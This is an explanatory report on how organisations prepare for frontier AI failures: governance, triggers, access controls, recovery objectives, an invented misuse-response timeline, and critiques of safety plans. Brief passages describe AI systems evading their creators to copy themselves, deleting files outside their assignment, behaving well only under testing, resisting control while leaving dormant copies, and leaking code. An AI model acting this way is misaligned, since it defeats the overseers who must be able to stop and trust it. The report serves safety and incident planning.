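# Governance, access controls and recovery testing before frontier AI failures

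## What can be put in place before an AI system fails

Preparing for AI failure is the part of risk management that an organisation does while its AI systems still work. The organisation decides who may stop a system, who may use it, what the system may access, and how work will continue if it becomes unavailable. Most of the ideas come from older practice in computing and emergency management. Since 2023, a branch of this work has dealt specifically with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

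Both developers and deployers prepare for AI failures. Developers, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), train frontier models and offer them to others. Deployers use those models in their own work or products, as when a bank uses Claude to answer customers. A developer can switch a model off for everyone, but a deployer can only decide how to manage without it, and may not learn of the failure before its customers do.

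An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts without authorisation or becomes unavailable. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The best-known official definition is narrower. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as hazards. Under this definition, an outage becomes an incident only once someone suffers a loss, though a financial loss is enough. The definition works well for counting damage but less well for a company deciding when to act, since the company would like to act before the damage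 occurs.

### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar kind is misuse, in which the model works as built and a person uses it to do harm. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case of a malicious actor who learns from a model how to build a weapon of mass destruction.

A model can take unauthorised action, meaning something nobody permitted, even when no user intends harm. In a mild case, a software agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools on its own) might delete files outside its assignment. In the extreme case, which Zhang and colleagues describe as loss of control, an AI system evades its creators and gathers resources to copy itself and gain power.

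Loss of service is much more common. Claude had two disruptions on 13 November 2026. According to Anthropic's incident reports, cited in Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, users could not log in from 9.58 UTC, and the company declared that problem solved two hours later. At 13.09 it acknowledged degraded performance across several services, including the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, and this lasted until 15.38. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reports that Pulsetic, a monitoring service, found more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November. Many of those were small faults in single features, so the count is a poor measure of how often the whole service was down.

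The remaining kind is withdrawal, whether ordered or voluntary. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Neither model had malfunctioned, but the government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding minor and the order unjustified, but complied. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, nineteen days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's report that the administration had also asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily,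 and that its chief executive had resisted. A voluntary withdrawal would have left customers with the same gap in access.

These kinds of failure overlap. In June the government was worried about misuse, but the effect on the customer was the loss of the model. Stopping a model is also the obvious way to contain misuse or unauthorised action, so a developer's safety measure can cause an outage for deployers. Each kind still needs its own plan, because different people are able to end each one. Engineers repair an outage, usually within hours, but they could not have restored Fable 5 in June, and deployers could not have known in advance how long the talks would last.

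### Governance, access controls and continuity testing

Pre-incident governance consists of the roles, decision rights, oversight and triggers that an organisation sets before an incident. A trigger is a condition that obliges someone to act, for example to escalate a warning or stop a system. One trigger in Meta's frontier framework requires the company to stop development if it assesses a model as having reached the framework's critical risk threshold and cannot mitigate the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

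An access control limits who may use or change a model, or what the model may reach. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a chosen group, while Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but more safety filters, serves the general public. Bove reports that when the government relaxed its order in late June, it first allowed a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey cover this. A deployer can limit what a model reaches by letting an agent read its customer records but not alter them.

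Continuity testing checks, by rehearsal or technical trial, whether essential work can continue or resume after a failure. The June withdrawal shows what such a test could have revealed. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian trade report, relays Anthropic's notice to software developers that new sessions in Claude products would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, that existing Fable 5 sessions would end in an error, and that requests to Fable 5 from outside software would fail. People who used Anthropic's own products therefore had a fallback, meaning another model, a simpler system or a manual process that takes over when the main one is unavailable. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to supply one themselves. Any of them could have pointed its software at a different model for an afternoon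 beforehand and checked the results. Tests range from a discussion around a table to a real switch of this kind.

### Before, during and after

Prevention makes a failure less likely or less severe. Response begins when someone notices a failure and tries to contain it. Recovery restores the interrupted work. Chinese law divides this sequence into four phases, which Zhang and colleagues use: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. They show that developers' published safety policies fit the first two phases. They say their interest is in these phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That focus is reasonable for a catastrophe that nobody could undo, but it gives a deployer little help with an outage or a government order, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities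 would not have prevented either.

Older guidance for computer systems also favors prevention where it is feasible and cost-effective, but mostly covers what to do after a disruption. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, consider it virtually impossible to remove every risk and divide the response into three phases. In activation and notification, someone assesses the outage, activates the plan and calls the recovery staff. In recovery, the staff restore operations, perhaps at another site or by other means. In reconstitution, they test and validate the system before normal operation resumes. Operators of an AI model could easily skip this last phase, because a model that answers again appears to have recovered even if its version or settings have changed.

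"Response" has a second source of confusion, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to clear up. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its brief of May 2026 separates three activities that people often lump together:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly before anything has happened. It runs in all directions and depends on trust. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.
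- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law requires it. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, gives developers 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Zhang and colleagues.
- Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident as it unfolds. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, with outside help where necessary.

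A company can do one of these well and another badly. It might report to the state on time while nobody on duty has the authority to shut the model down. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates a capacity to respond. It also argues that near misses should generally be shared voluntarily, because broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to find and make companies wary of sharing anything. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, as it notes in its slides for a government workshop two days later. Its members would have to file the reports, however, so its case for narrow duties warrants some caution, though the distinction between reporting, voluntary sharing and response is still useful.

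### How long, and how much may be lost

Recovery planning depends mainly on two numbers. The recovery time objective is the longest interruption that an organisation has decided it can tolerate. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured as time back from the failure, that the organisation can tolerate losing.

Take an invented hospital whose emergency department uses a triage assistant built on a developer's model. The assistant reads a nurse's notes and proposes how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Staff judge that they can manage for 60 minutes without it before the queue becomes unsafe. Swanson and colleagues would call those 60 minutes the maximum tolerable downtime of the *process*, and would apply the recovery time objective to the *system* beneath it. The system's figure must normally be the shorter of the two, because work has piled up in the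 meantime:

recovery time objective + time to catch up ≤ maximum tolerable downtime

If nurses need 15 minutes to enter the patients they sorted on paper, the assistant has to be restored within 45 minutes. Those 45 minutes start when the assistant fails, not when someone notices, so spending 20 of them looking for a manager who can authorise the switch to paper leaves only 25.

The recovery point objective is a separate choice. If the hospital accepts losing ten minutes of assessments, the assistant must save its records somewhere safe at least every ten minutes, however fast it restarts. A task that ends in an error, as Fable 5 sessions did in June, loses whatever it had not yet saved.

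The hospital's 45-minute objective looks demanding against the events of 2026. The second Claude disruption of 13 November lasted about two and a half hours, and the June withdrawal lasted nineteen days. The hospital cannot repair another organisation's model, so in either case it would meet its objective only by switching to a fallback. Paper might be enough for the November afternoon. Swanson and colleagues regard manual processing as typically acceptable only for short disruptions, which rules it out for June and leaves a second model or a simpler scoring system, either of which would cost money all year round. Longer interruptions cost more, but so does arranging a faster recovery, so they recommend that each organisation find the point where the two cost curves cross.

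### Where the practice comes from

These objectives belong to computer contingency planning, which developed around data centres, backup tapes and alternate sites. The 2010 guide by Swanson and colleagues, Special Publication 800-34 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out seven steps for federal agencies, from a policy statement and an analysis of how an outage would affect the agency's work to regular testing and upkeep of the plan. The guide deals with information systems, while other plans cover the continuity of the work itself. Business continuity standards address this broader subject. The main international one, ISO 22301, sets requirements for how any organisation manages its continuity.

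Frontier safety frameworks have a different origin. Each is a developer's published policy on severe risks, setting out which safeguards apply at which level of capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies committed at a summit in Seoul to publishing one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025. These policies are aimed far more at weapons and cyberattacks than at a hospital losing its software. A Chinese standards committee has brought the two approaches closer together. Its guidelines of September 2025, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, cover all four phases of emergency response for generative AI services and grade incidents by severity.

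### Three claims that need different evidence

Many arguments about preparation fail to distinguish whether a plan exists, whether it works when someone uses it, and whether having it reduces harm. METR's counts are evidence about whether plans exist. When a policy includes a halting condition, nobody can tell from the document whether the company would halt.

Trials and real events show whether a plan works. Anthropic announced the shutdown of two models on the day the government's order came, which is decent evidence that a developer can withdraw a model quickly when legally compelled. This doesn't show that the company would do the same on its own judgement, with revenue at stake.

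Reduced harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The invented hospital might switch to paper in ten minutes and help no one, if the assistant would have come back in twelve. A hospital that rehearses may also have more staff and better equipment, which could explain its good results. Having a plan might even make the hospital confident enough to rely on the assistant more than it should. The Frontier Model Forum's statement that organisations with tested procedures are "better positioned to respond effectively" is a claim of this third kind. It is plausible, but the Forum offers no data for it.

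People who have thought carefully about preparation disagree mainly over five questions of fact. The first is whether people stop when they get a warning. The second is whether access controls hold when a determined user, or the model itself, tries to get around them. The third is whether tests predict recovery from a real failure, which seldom unfolds as planned. The fourth is whether prepared organisations suffer less harm than otherwise similar unprepared ones. The fifth is whether arrangements last, given that a company can rewrite its own rules when a competitor pulls ahead.

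## The case for preparing in advance

The argument for preparation has four premises. Prevention will sometimes fail. People make worse decisions under time pressure when nobody knows who has the authority to decide. Developers have to build some tools, such as a way to return to an earlier model, before an emergency begins. Preparation costs little compared with a severe incident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave an early and detailed version of this argument for frontier AI. It covers only models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. Once other people have copies of the weights, a developer can enforce almost none of the restrictions the paper proposes.

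They still think prevention is better than response, but they expect it to fail sometimes. Tests before release cannot cover every use, and some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is targeted by determined attackers. A deceptive model might behave well during testing. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or the developer updates it. Scientists, officials and company staff who met in Singapore in May 2026 came to a similar view. They added societal resilience as a fourth area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

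Keeping out malicious users would not be enough either. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide presentation from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. The sample comes from press reports and predates today's models, so the proportion may be quite different now.

The clearest examples of time pressure come from outside AI. O'Brien and colleagues show how fast automated systems can fail with the case of Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. Spending half an hour finding out who could switch the software off would have used up most of the time in which doing so could limit the losses. The evidence from AI is thinner. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that preparation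 helped to cut red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot, but this is a company's account of its own performance.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and "sometimes improvised". Their agenda draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop. They think an effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application or pausing the training that adapts a model to a customer.

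Rollback, the replacement of a faulty model or configuration with an earlier one, is the best example of a tool that has to exist beforehand. The developer needs the earlier model in working order, enough computers to run it for everyone, and some evidence that it doesn't have the same fault. Customers need software that still works with the earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if it accepts shorter texts than the model it replaces, longer requests will break. It also takes time to list the customers who must keep their access during a restriction and to arrange contracts that permit the restriction.

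The premise about cost is the weakest of the four, because it depends on how much good the preparation does. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but did not include them among their ten most important priorities. This suggests they considered playbooks cheap and useful rather than decisive. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market, though the ones they list concern testing, auditing, standards and public investment rather than playbooks.

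A simple calculation shows what the premise requires. Preparation pays for itself if

yearly cost < yearly chance of a severe incident × loss avoided by being prepared

Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on preparation and a severe incident would cost $500 million. If preparation reduces the loss by a tenth, it saves $50 million per incident, and the spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an incident exceeds 4 per cent a year. If it reduces the loss by only a hundredth, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Preparation also helps with ordinary outages, so a deployer can often justify a fallback without assuming a catastrophe.

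### The Institute's framework and its successors

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their framework from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. It has four stages:

- **Prepare.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns authority, writes and rehearses a response plan, and agrees fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety.
- **Monitor and analyse.** Staff collect signals from automated checks, repeated tests, users, outside researchers and the press. They separate real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones upwards.
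- **Execute.** The developer judges how severe the incident is, contains it, tells the authorities and affected customers, starts the fallbacks and begins to repair the cause.
- **Recover and follow up.** Someone with authority decides whether the model may return. The developer then investigates why it did not foresee the incident and changes its plans accordingly.

The framework also has five kinds of response, which a developer can combine. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones, and can limit how often people use the model. It can also remove a feature, such as the ability to act without supervision, or prohibit certain uses, especially high-stakes ones. Finally, it can shut the model down, which may mean withdrawing it from the market, cutting its power or deleting it.

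Developers need many options because a complete shutdown harms innocent customers, and a developer with no milder option may hesitate for too long. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either yet. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it.

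Later work has mostly added to this design. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places the same responses within defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure is not fatal. In December of that year, Neilon (2024) complained in *From Crisis to Control* that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for such incidents but had published no further details. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) listed protocols for restoring functions after an emergency among its examples of resilience measures.

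Much of the recent writing deals with loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists two reports from the research organisation RAND and a playbook from Apollo Research, all from 2025, and then draws his own distinction between two kinds of incident. When several AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up in advance, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. When an AI system deliberately resists control, he recommends increasingly severe measures that people authorise as they go, because an intelligent opponent would adapt to a fixed response.

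His measures fall into three classes of severity. The lowest includes automatic kill switches and closer monitoring. The highest includes shutting down power supplies, which would be catastrophic and which he would accept only to prevent something worse. He thinks that circuit breakers would meet little political resistance and could be built now. It is plausible that preparation requires few resources for the lowest class, but not for the highest, since a country would need protected supplies of food, medicine and electricity before it could tolerate such a shutdown.

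### Who owns the risk

A response plan works only if the organisation has settled who is responsible. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) assigns responsibility using practices from banking, aviation and other industries with long experience of managing risk. Each serious risk has a risk owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the owners, but owns none of the risks, because anyone who reviews their own decisions has a conflict of interest.

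The board of directors oversees senior management, usually through a committee for risk or audit. Internal auditors check whether the arrangements work and report to that committee instead of to the managers they audit. Outside auditors add expertise and independence. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can end up being done only for show.

They also show how to write a trigger that is hard to dispute later, by pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. In their hypothetical example, development of a model that scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill may continue only if the developer's security has reached a specified level. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage below 1 per cent. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, development has to stop until it can. They argue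 that most of this work should take place before the final training run, partly because a release deadline creates commercial pressure to compromise. They concede that it remains difficult to connect a test score to a probability of damage, so the 1 per cent figure is more a goal than a measurement.

The large developers have bodies of roughly these kinds. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about severe risks and makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decisions. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, response plans go to internal councils for approval. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Campos and colleagues mention as separate from the board but able to fulfil a similar oversight function. Such groups suit decisions that can wait for a meeting, such as whether to release a model.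 They cannot respond to an alert in the middle of the night, so the plan has to give someone on duty the authority to act.

### Who may stop the model

O'Brien and colleagues leave the exact division of authority to each developer, but they set out the questions each developer must settle, including how much to automate. A filter that blocks dangerous answers has to act automatically, because the harm may be done by the time a person has read the answer. People still need a way to intervene when no threshold has been crossed, since whoever wrote the thresholds will have missed something.

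A company must also decide in advance how many people may stop an AI system. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the production line could halt it by pulling the Andon cord. Sharing authority this widely makes both necessary and mistaken stops more likely. One compromise is to set a low bar for mild restrictions and a high one for severe restrictions. The company's plan must also name deputies for when senior people are unavailable, and the company has to decide how binding the plan is.

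Responders need to protect evidence from the first minutes, because the repair may destroy it. Brennen's list of nine topics for a response policy includes how to reproduce and verify an incident, who keeps custody of the affected systems and data, and when to watch an intruder or intervene. That last choice is difficult because blocking an account ends the misuse but warns the person behind it. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, lists more that responders should treat as part of an incident, including the model and its data, prompts, outputs, the documents the model consulted, the tools it was allowed to use and the decisions people had delegated to it.

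O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers sort customers into notification groups in advance and call the safety-critical ones first. Individual subscribers can wait for an email. Authorities and other developers may also need early notice, particularly if other models could have the same weakness. Incidents that concern several countries need their own agreed escalation thresholds, which are the subject of *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

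### A misuse case from first alert to restored service

Suppose that a developer has a new model in general use and keeps the previous one ready. Its plan has three severity levels:

| Level | Condition | Who may act alone | Strongest step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse comes from accounts that the developer can identify | Duty analyst | Block the accounts |
| 2 | Misuse continues after blocking, or outsiders report losses | Shift lead | Remove a feature for all but listed safety-critical customers |
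| 3 | Nobody can separate misuse from ordinary use, or severe harm is plausible and the cause unknown | Head of security or deputy; the shift lead if neither answers within 15 minutes | Withdraw the model |

One Saturday night, a criminal group starts using the new model to write and send messages that impersonate a bank.

| Time | Who | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 02.10 | Monitoring system | Alerts the duty analyst, because more than 25 linked accounts have produced similar messages within an hour |
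| 02.18 | Duty analyst | Confirms that this is not one of the company's own tests, declares level 1, saves the logs and the model's settings, and blocks the accounts |
| 02.40 | Duty analyst | Sees the same messages from new accounts, reads the bank's report that customers have lost money, declares level 2 and hands over to the shift lead |
| 02.45 | Shift lead | Switches off the model's ability to send messages, and has the liaison officer inform the bank and the national cybersecurity agency |
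| 02.50 | Shift lead | Finds that the misuse continues through other companies' products, where the developer cannot tell users apart; declares level 3 and calls the head of security and the deputy, who are both asleep |
| 03.05 | Shift lead | Withdraws the model from everyone except listed customers, and orders a check of the previous model |
| 03.15 | Customer manager | Calls safety-critical customers who have lost service, starting with hospitals |
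| 03.45 | Shift lead | Learns that the previous model refuses the criminals' requests, and moves all the affected customers to it |
| 06.30 | Head of security | Reads the record and confirms the withdrawal |
| Mon 10.00 | Risk owner | Applies to restore the new model, after engineers have repaired it and an outside tester has failed to repeat the misuse |
| Mon 15.00 | Release committee | Hears the chief risk officer's advice and allows the model back for a tenth of customers |
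| Wed 15.00 | Release committee | Finds no recurrence and restores full service |

The developer withdraws the model 55 minutes after the first alert, and 15 of those minutes are spent waiting for two people to answer their phones. Without the rule about deputies, the model would have stayed in use until 06.30, nearly three and a half hours longer. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which the leader of the security team shuts down a model before dawn while the chief executive sleeps.

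The invented hospital from the previous section needs its triage assistant back within 45 minutes. It buys the assistant from a software supplier, so the developer doesn't have the hospital on its list of safety-critical customers. The assistant stops at 03.05, and nurses work on paper until it returns on the previous model at 03.45, with five minutes to spare. If the shift lead had ordered the check of the previous model ten minutes later, the hospital would have missed its objective, even though the developer handled the misuse well.

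Restoring service takes much longer than withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for bringing back a model that has been found capable of causing a catastrophe, preferably with outside auditors involved. They also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee minimum uptime, because penalties for downtime would push a company to bring a dangerous model back early. In the invented case, reviewers add the supplier's hospitals to the list two weeks later. They also have to consider whether 25 accounts was a sensible trigger, given that the bank's customers were already losing money half an hour after the alert.

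The example is an easy case for the plan because the monitoring worked, the misuse was of a kind that people recognise at once, and the previous model happened to be safe. A shift lead who withdrew the model over a false alarm would needlessly interrupt thousands of businesses and might be slower to act the next time.

### Planning for incidents nobody has imagined

Planning functions rather than scenarios is the usual answer to the objection that a company will prepare for the wrong thing because nobody will have thought of the worst incidents. Whatever happens, somebody has to notice it, decide how serious it is, limit the damage, keep the evidence, tell people and restore the work. The shift lead's authority in the example would have been just as useful if the model had been giving dangerous medical advice.

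O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for risks that nobody has yet identified. The training would cover general severity thresholds, temporary restrictions to apply during an investigation, and whom staff should pass problems to. Brennen similarly argues in a presentation that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because these systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan would describe what to do with the system during those weeks, and it can be written without knowing the cause.

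Scenarios are still necessary for testing the functions. A company that wants to know whether its shutdown procedure works has to imagine a reason to use it. But staff may imagine only what they already expect. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) finds that developers' published frameworks rely on workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, with no systematic method for finding hazards. He proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and other industries. On this view, accidents often come from bad interactions between parts that each work properly, so the analyst studies who controls what.

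The method has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses that would be unacceptable and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Next, the analyst draws a diagram showing every controller (a person, team or program), the commands it gives and the information it gets back.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody gives the command, someone gives it when it does harm, someone gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. In the fourth step, the analyst works out what could cause each of these, and those causes are the scenarios.

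Mylius illustrates this with a developer that uses an AI agent for its own research and fears that the agent will send confidential code outside the company. One command in his diagram lets the safety team shut the agent down. The team might fail to do so while code is leaving, do so too late, or do so when nothing has happened. It might also keep the agent off long after finishing its investigation, which delays the company's research.

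The same questions apply to the invented misuse case. A shift lead might withdraw the model too late because the alert went to the wrong team, the phone list was out of date, the lead's account lacked the technical permission, or a colleague had been blamed for a false alarm the month before. Staff can rehearse for each of these problems, and a different person can fix each one, without anyone having to predict what the criminals will do.

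There is some evidence that STPA finds real problems. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to examine the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, although the conclusion is the company's own, was made in hindsight, and concerns ordinary software. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds, tests and emergency procedures.

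Planning by function depends on someone noticing an incident, and adding more scenarios would not change that. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some harms, such as the gradual social effects of many people using AI, may never look like an incident, and they are unsure what a developer should do about them.

It also assumes that the developer can still restrict the model, which is no longer true once someone has stolen the weights. Gruetzemacher raises a harder case, in which an AI system that resists control leaves dormant copies elsewhere and returns when people relax the restrictions. He therefore insists on removing the threat before lifting containment, but doesn't claim that anyone knows how to confirm that it is gone.

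Finally, restricting first and investigating later is a safe general rule only where people can manage without the system. *SoK* therefore recommends reduced or manual operation as part of the response in critical infrastructure, which requires knowing who depends on the model and for what. STPA can help identify these dependencies only as far as its diagram extends. If the analyst stops at the developer's direct customers, the diagram will include the software supplier but omit the hospitals it serves.

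## Two cases against relying on the developer's own arrangements

In the invented misuse case, the developer's staff followed its plan, and the plan worked. Two groups of critics doubt that anyone should count on this. The first group thinks a company's internal arrangements are largely paperwork that satisfies regulators but does little to help the person on duty at 02.50. The second accepts that a company may keep all its written promises, but objects that the individual company is the wrong focus, because a serious failure spreads through organisations that no single developer controls.

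### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that a disaster plan can be sincere, detailed and useless. He studied American plans for very large oil spills, for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and for surviving a nuclear war. He called them fantasy documents because they gave little guidance to anyone who had to act, yet reassured regulators, the public and often the organisation itself that experts had the danger under control. He did not accuse the planners of lying, and many of them believed in their work.

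In Clarke's explanation, a fire brigade plans well for house fires because every fire exposes mistakes in the plan. Nobody gets that feedback from an event that has never happened, but the authorities may still demand a plan before they let an organisation operate. The planners then borrow from something familiar, treating a giant spill as a larger version of a small one, or an escape from a nuclear accident as a kind of hurricane evacuation, and the borrowed figures make an unknown danger look like a calculated risk.

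The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the local terminal, had promised in a plan that its equipment would reach a spill in about five hours. Its response barge was out of service that night and took more than twelve hours to arrive.

Clarke wrote long before frontier AI, but his argument suggests asking whether a developer's staff have recently done what their plan requires, or something close to it. Staff at a large developer block abusive accounts all the time, so they know whether that procedure works, but they rarely withdraw a whole model. Nobody has practical experience of containing a capable model that resists, and Gruetzemacher's most severe measure, shutting down power supplies, is also very far from practical experience. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical rule that ties a test score to a 1 per cent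 yearly chance of damage, which is the sort of number Clarke distrusted. Unlike the planners Clarke described, they say openly that they cannot yet link the score to the chance of damage.

The argument therefore counts against only the parts of a frontier safety framework that staff have written but not practised. Unfortunately, the parts they have practised mostly concern the milder events.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

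Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought that even workable safeguards could make things worse. *Normal Accidents* (1984) deals with accidents in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow traced them to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that its parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is going on. He argued that a system with both will eventually have such an accident, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

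Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the controls had sent the signal to close it, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor for more than two hours and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. Perrow also described the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure.

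A new safeguard is one more part that can fail, and it can hide the condition of the parts around it. People may also trade the extra safety for some other benefit, as ships' captains did when they had radar and sailed faster in fog.

The usual case for redundancy multiplies probabilities, and this is where it can go wrong. Suppose that a developer has two ways to stop a model and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Now suppose that both depend on the same login system, which is down once in every 500 attempts:

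chance that both fail ≈ 1/500 + 1/10,000 = 0.0021

That is about 21 times the chance the developer had calculated. A third method of stopping the model would barely lower that chance if staff needed the same login to use it. Engineers call it correlated failure when two systems fail together, either from a shared cause or because one overloads the other. A rule that moves every customer to the previous model can also cause correlated failure if that model has too few computers to serve them.

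Perrow saw a further difficulty in deciding who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need fixed instructions from the centre because there is no time for debate, but when a system is also complex, people on the spot need discretion because the instructions will not fit what has happened. An organisation cannot fully provide both. The invented developer's plan has the same tension, because the 25-account trigger and the 15-minute rule are fixed but the shift lead still had to judge whether the misuse could no longer be separated from ordinary use.

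Whether AI has Perrow's two properties depends on how people use it. A chatbot that gives one reader a bad answer is loosely coupled to everything else, since the reader can ignore the answer. A group of agents that can move money and give one another instructions is much closer to Perrow's reactors. Perrow proposed abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restricting or redesigning less dangerous systems. The equivalent for a deployer would often be to remove a connection rather than guard it, for example by taking away an agent's ability to delete records instead of setting an alarm for deletions.

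Other researchers disagreed with his pessimism. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly coupled, and found that they ran for years with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, backup by colleagues, and a habit of letting junior staff stop an operation that looked wrong. If they were right, how well a safeguard works depends on the people around it. Former insiders now make a similar point about AI companies.

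### Rules without a safety culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. *The Atlantic* published his reasons for leaving as "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

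He criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In the essay, parts of which appear in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he traces the practice to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". In an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said it had worked well for chatbots. In his view, agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy, and OpenAI was nowhere near providing them.

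Robinson says developers should draw on safety expertise from other fields, and that they need new science to make sure more capable models choose safely when nobody is watching. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He told NPR that if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a commercial flight, other checks prevent a disaster, and that AI companies lack this kind of infrastructure.

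Culture matters to pre-incident governance because every framework leaves something to judgement. Staff have to decide whether a test result crosses a threshold, or whether an odd log entry justifies waking the head of security. If they expect to fix problems later, they can decide each doubtful case in favour of the launch without breaking any rules.

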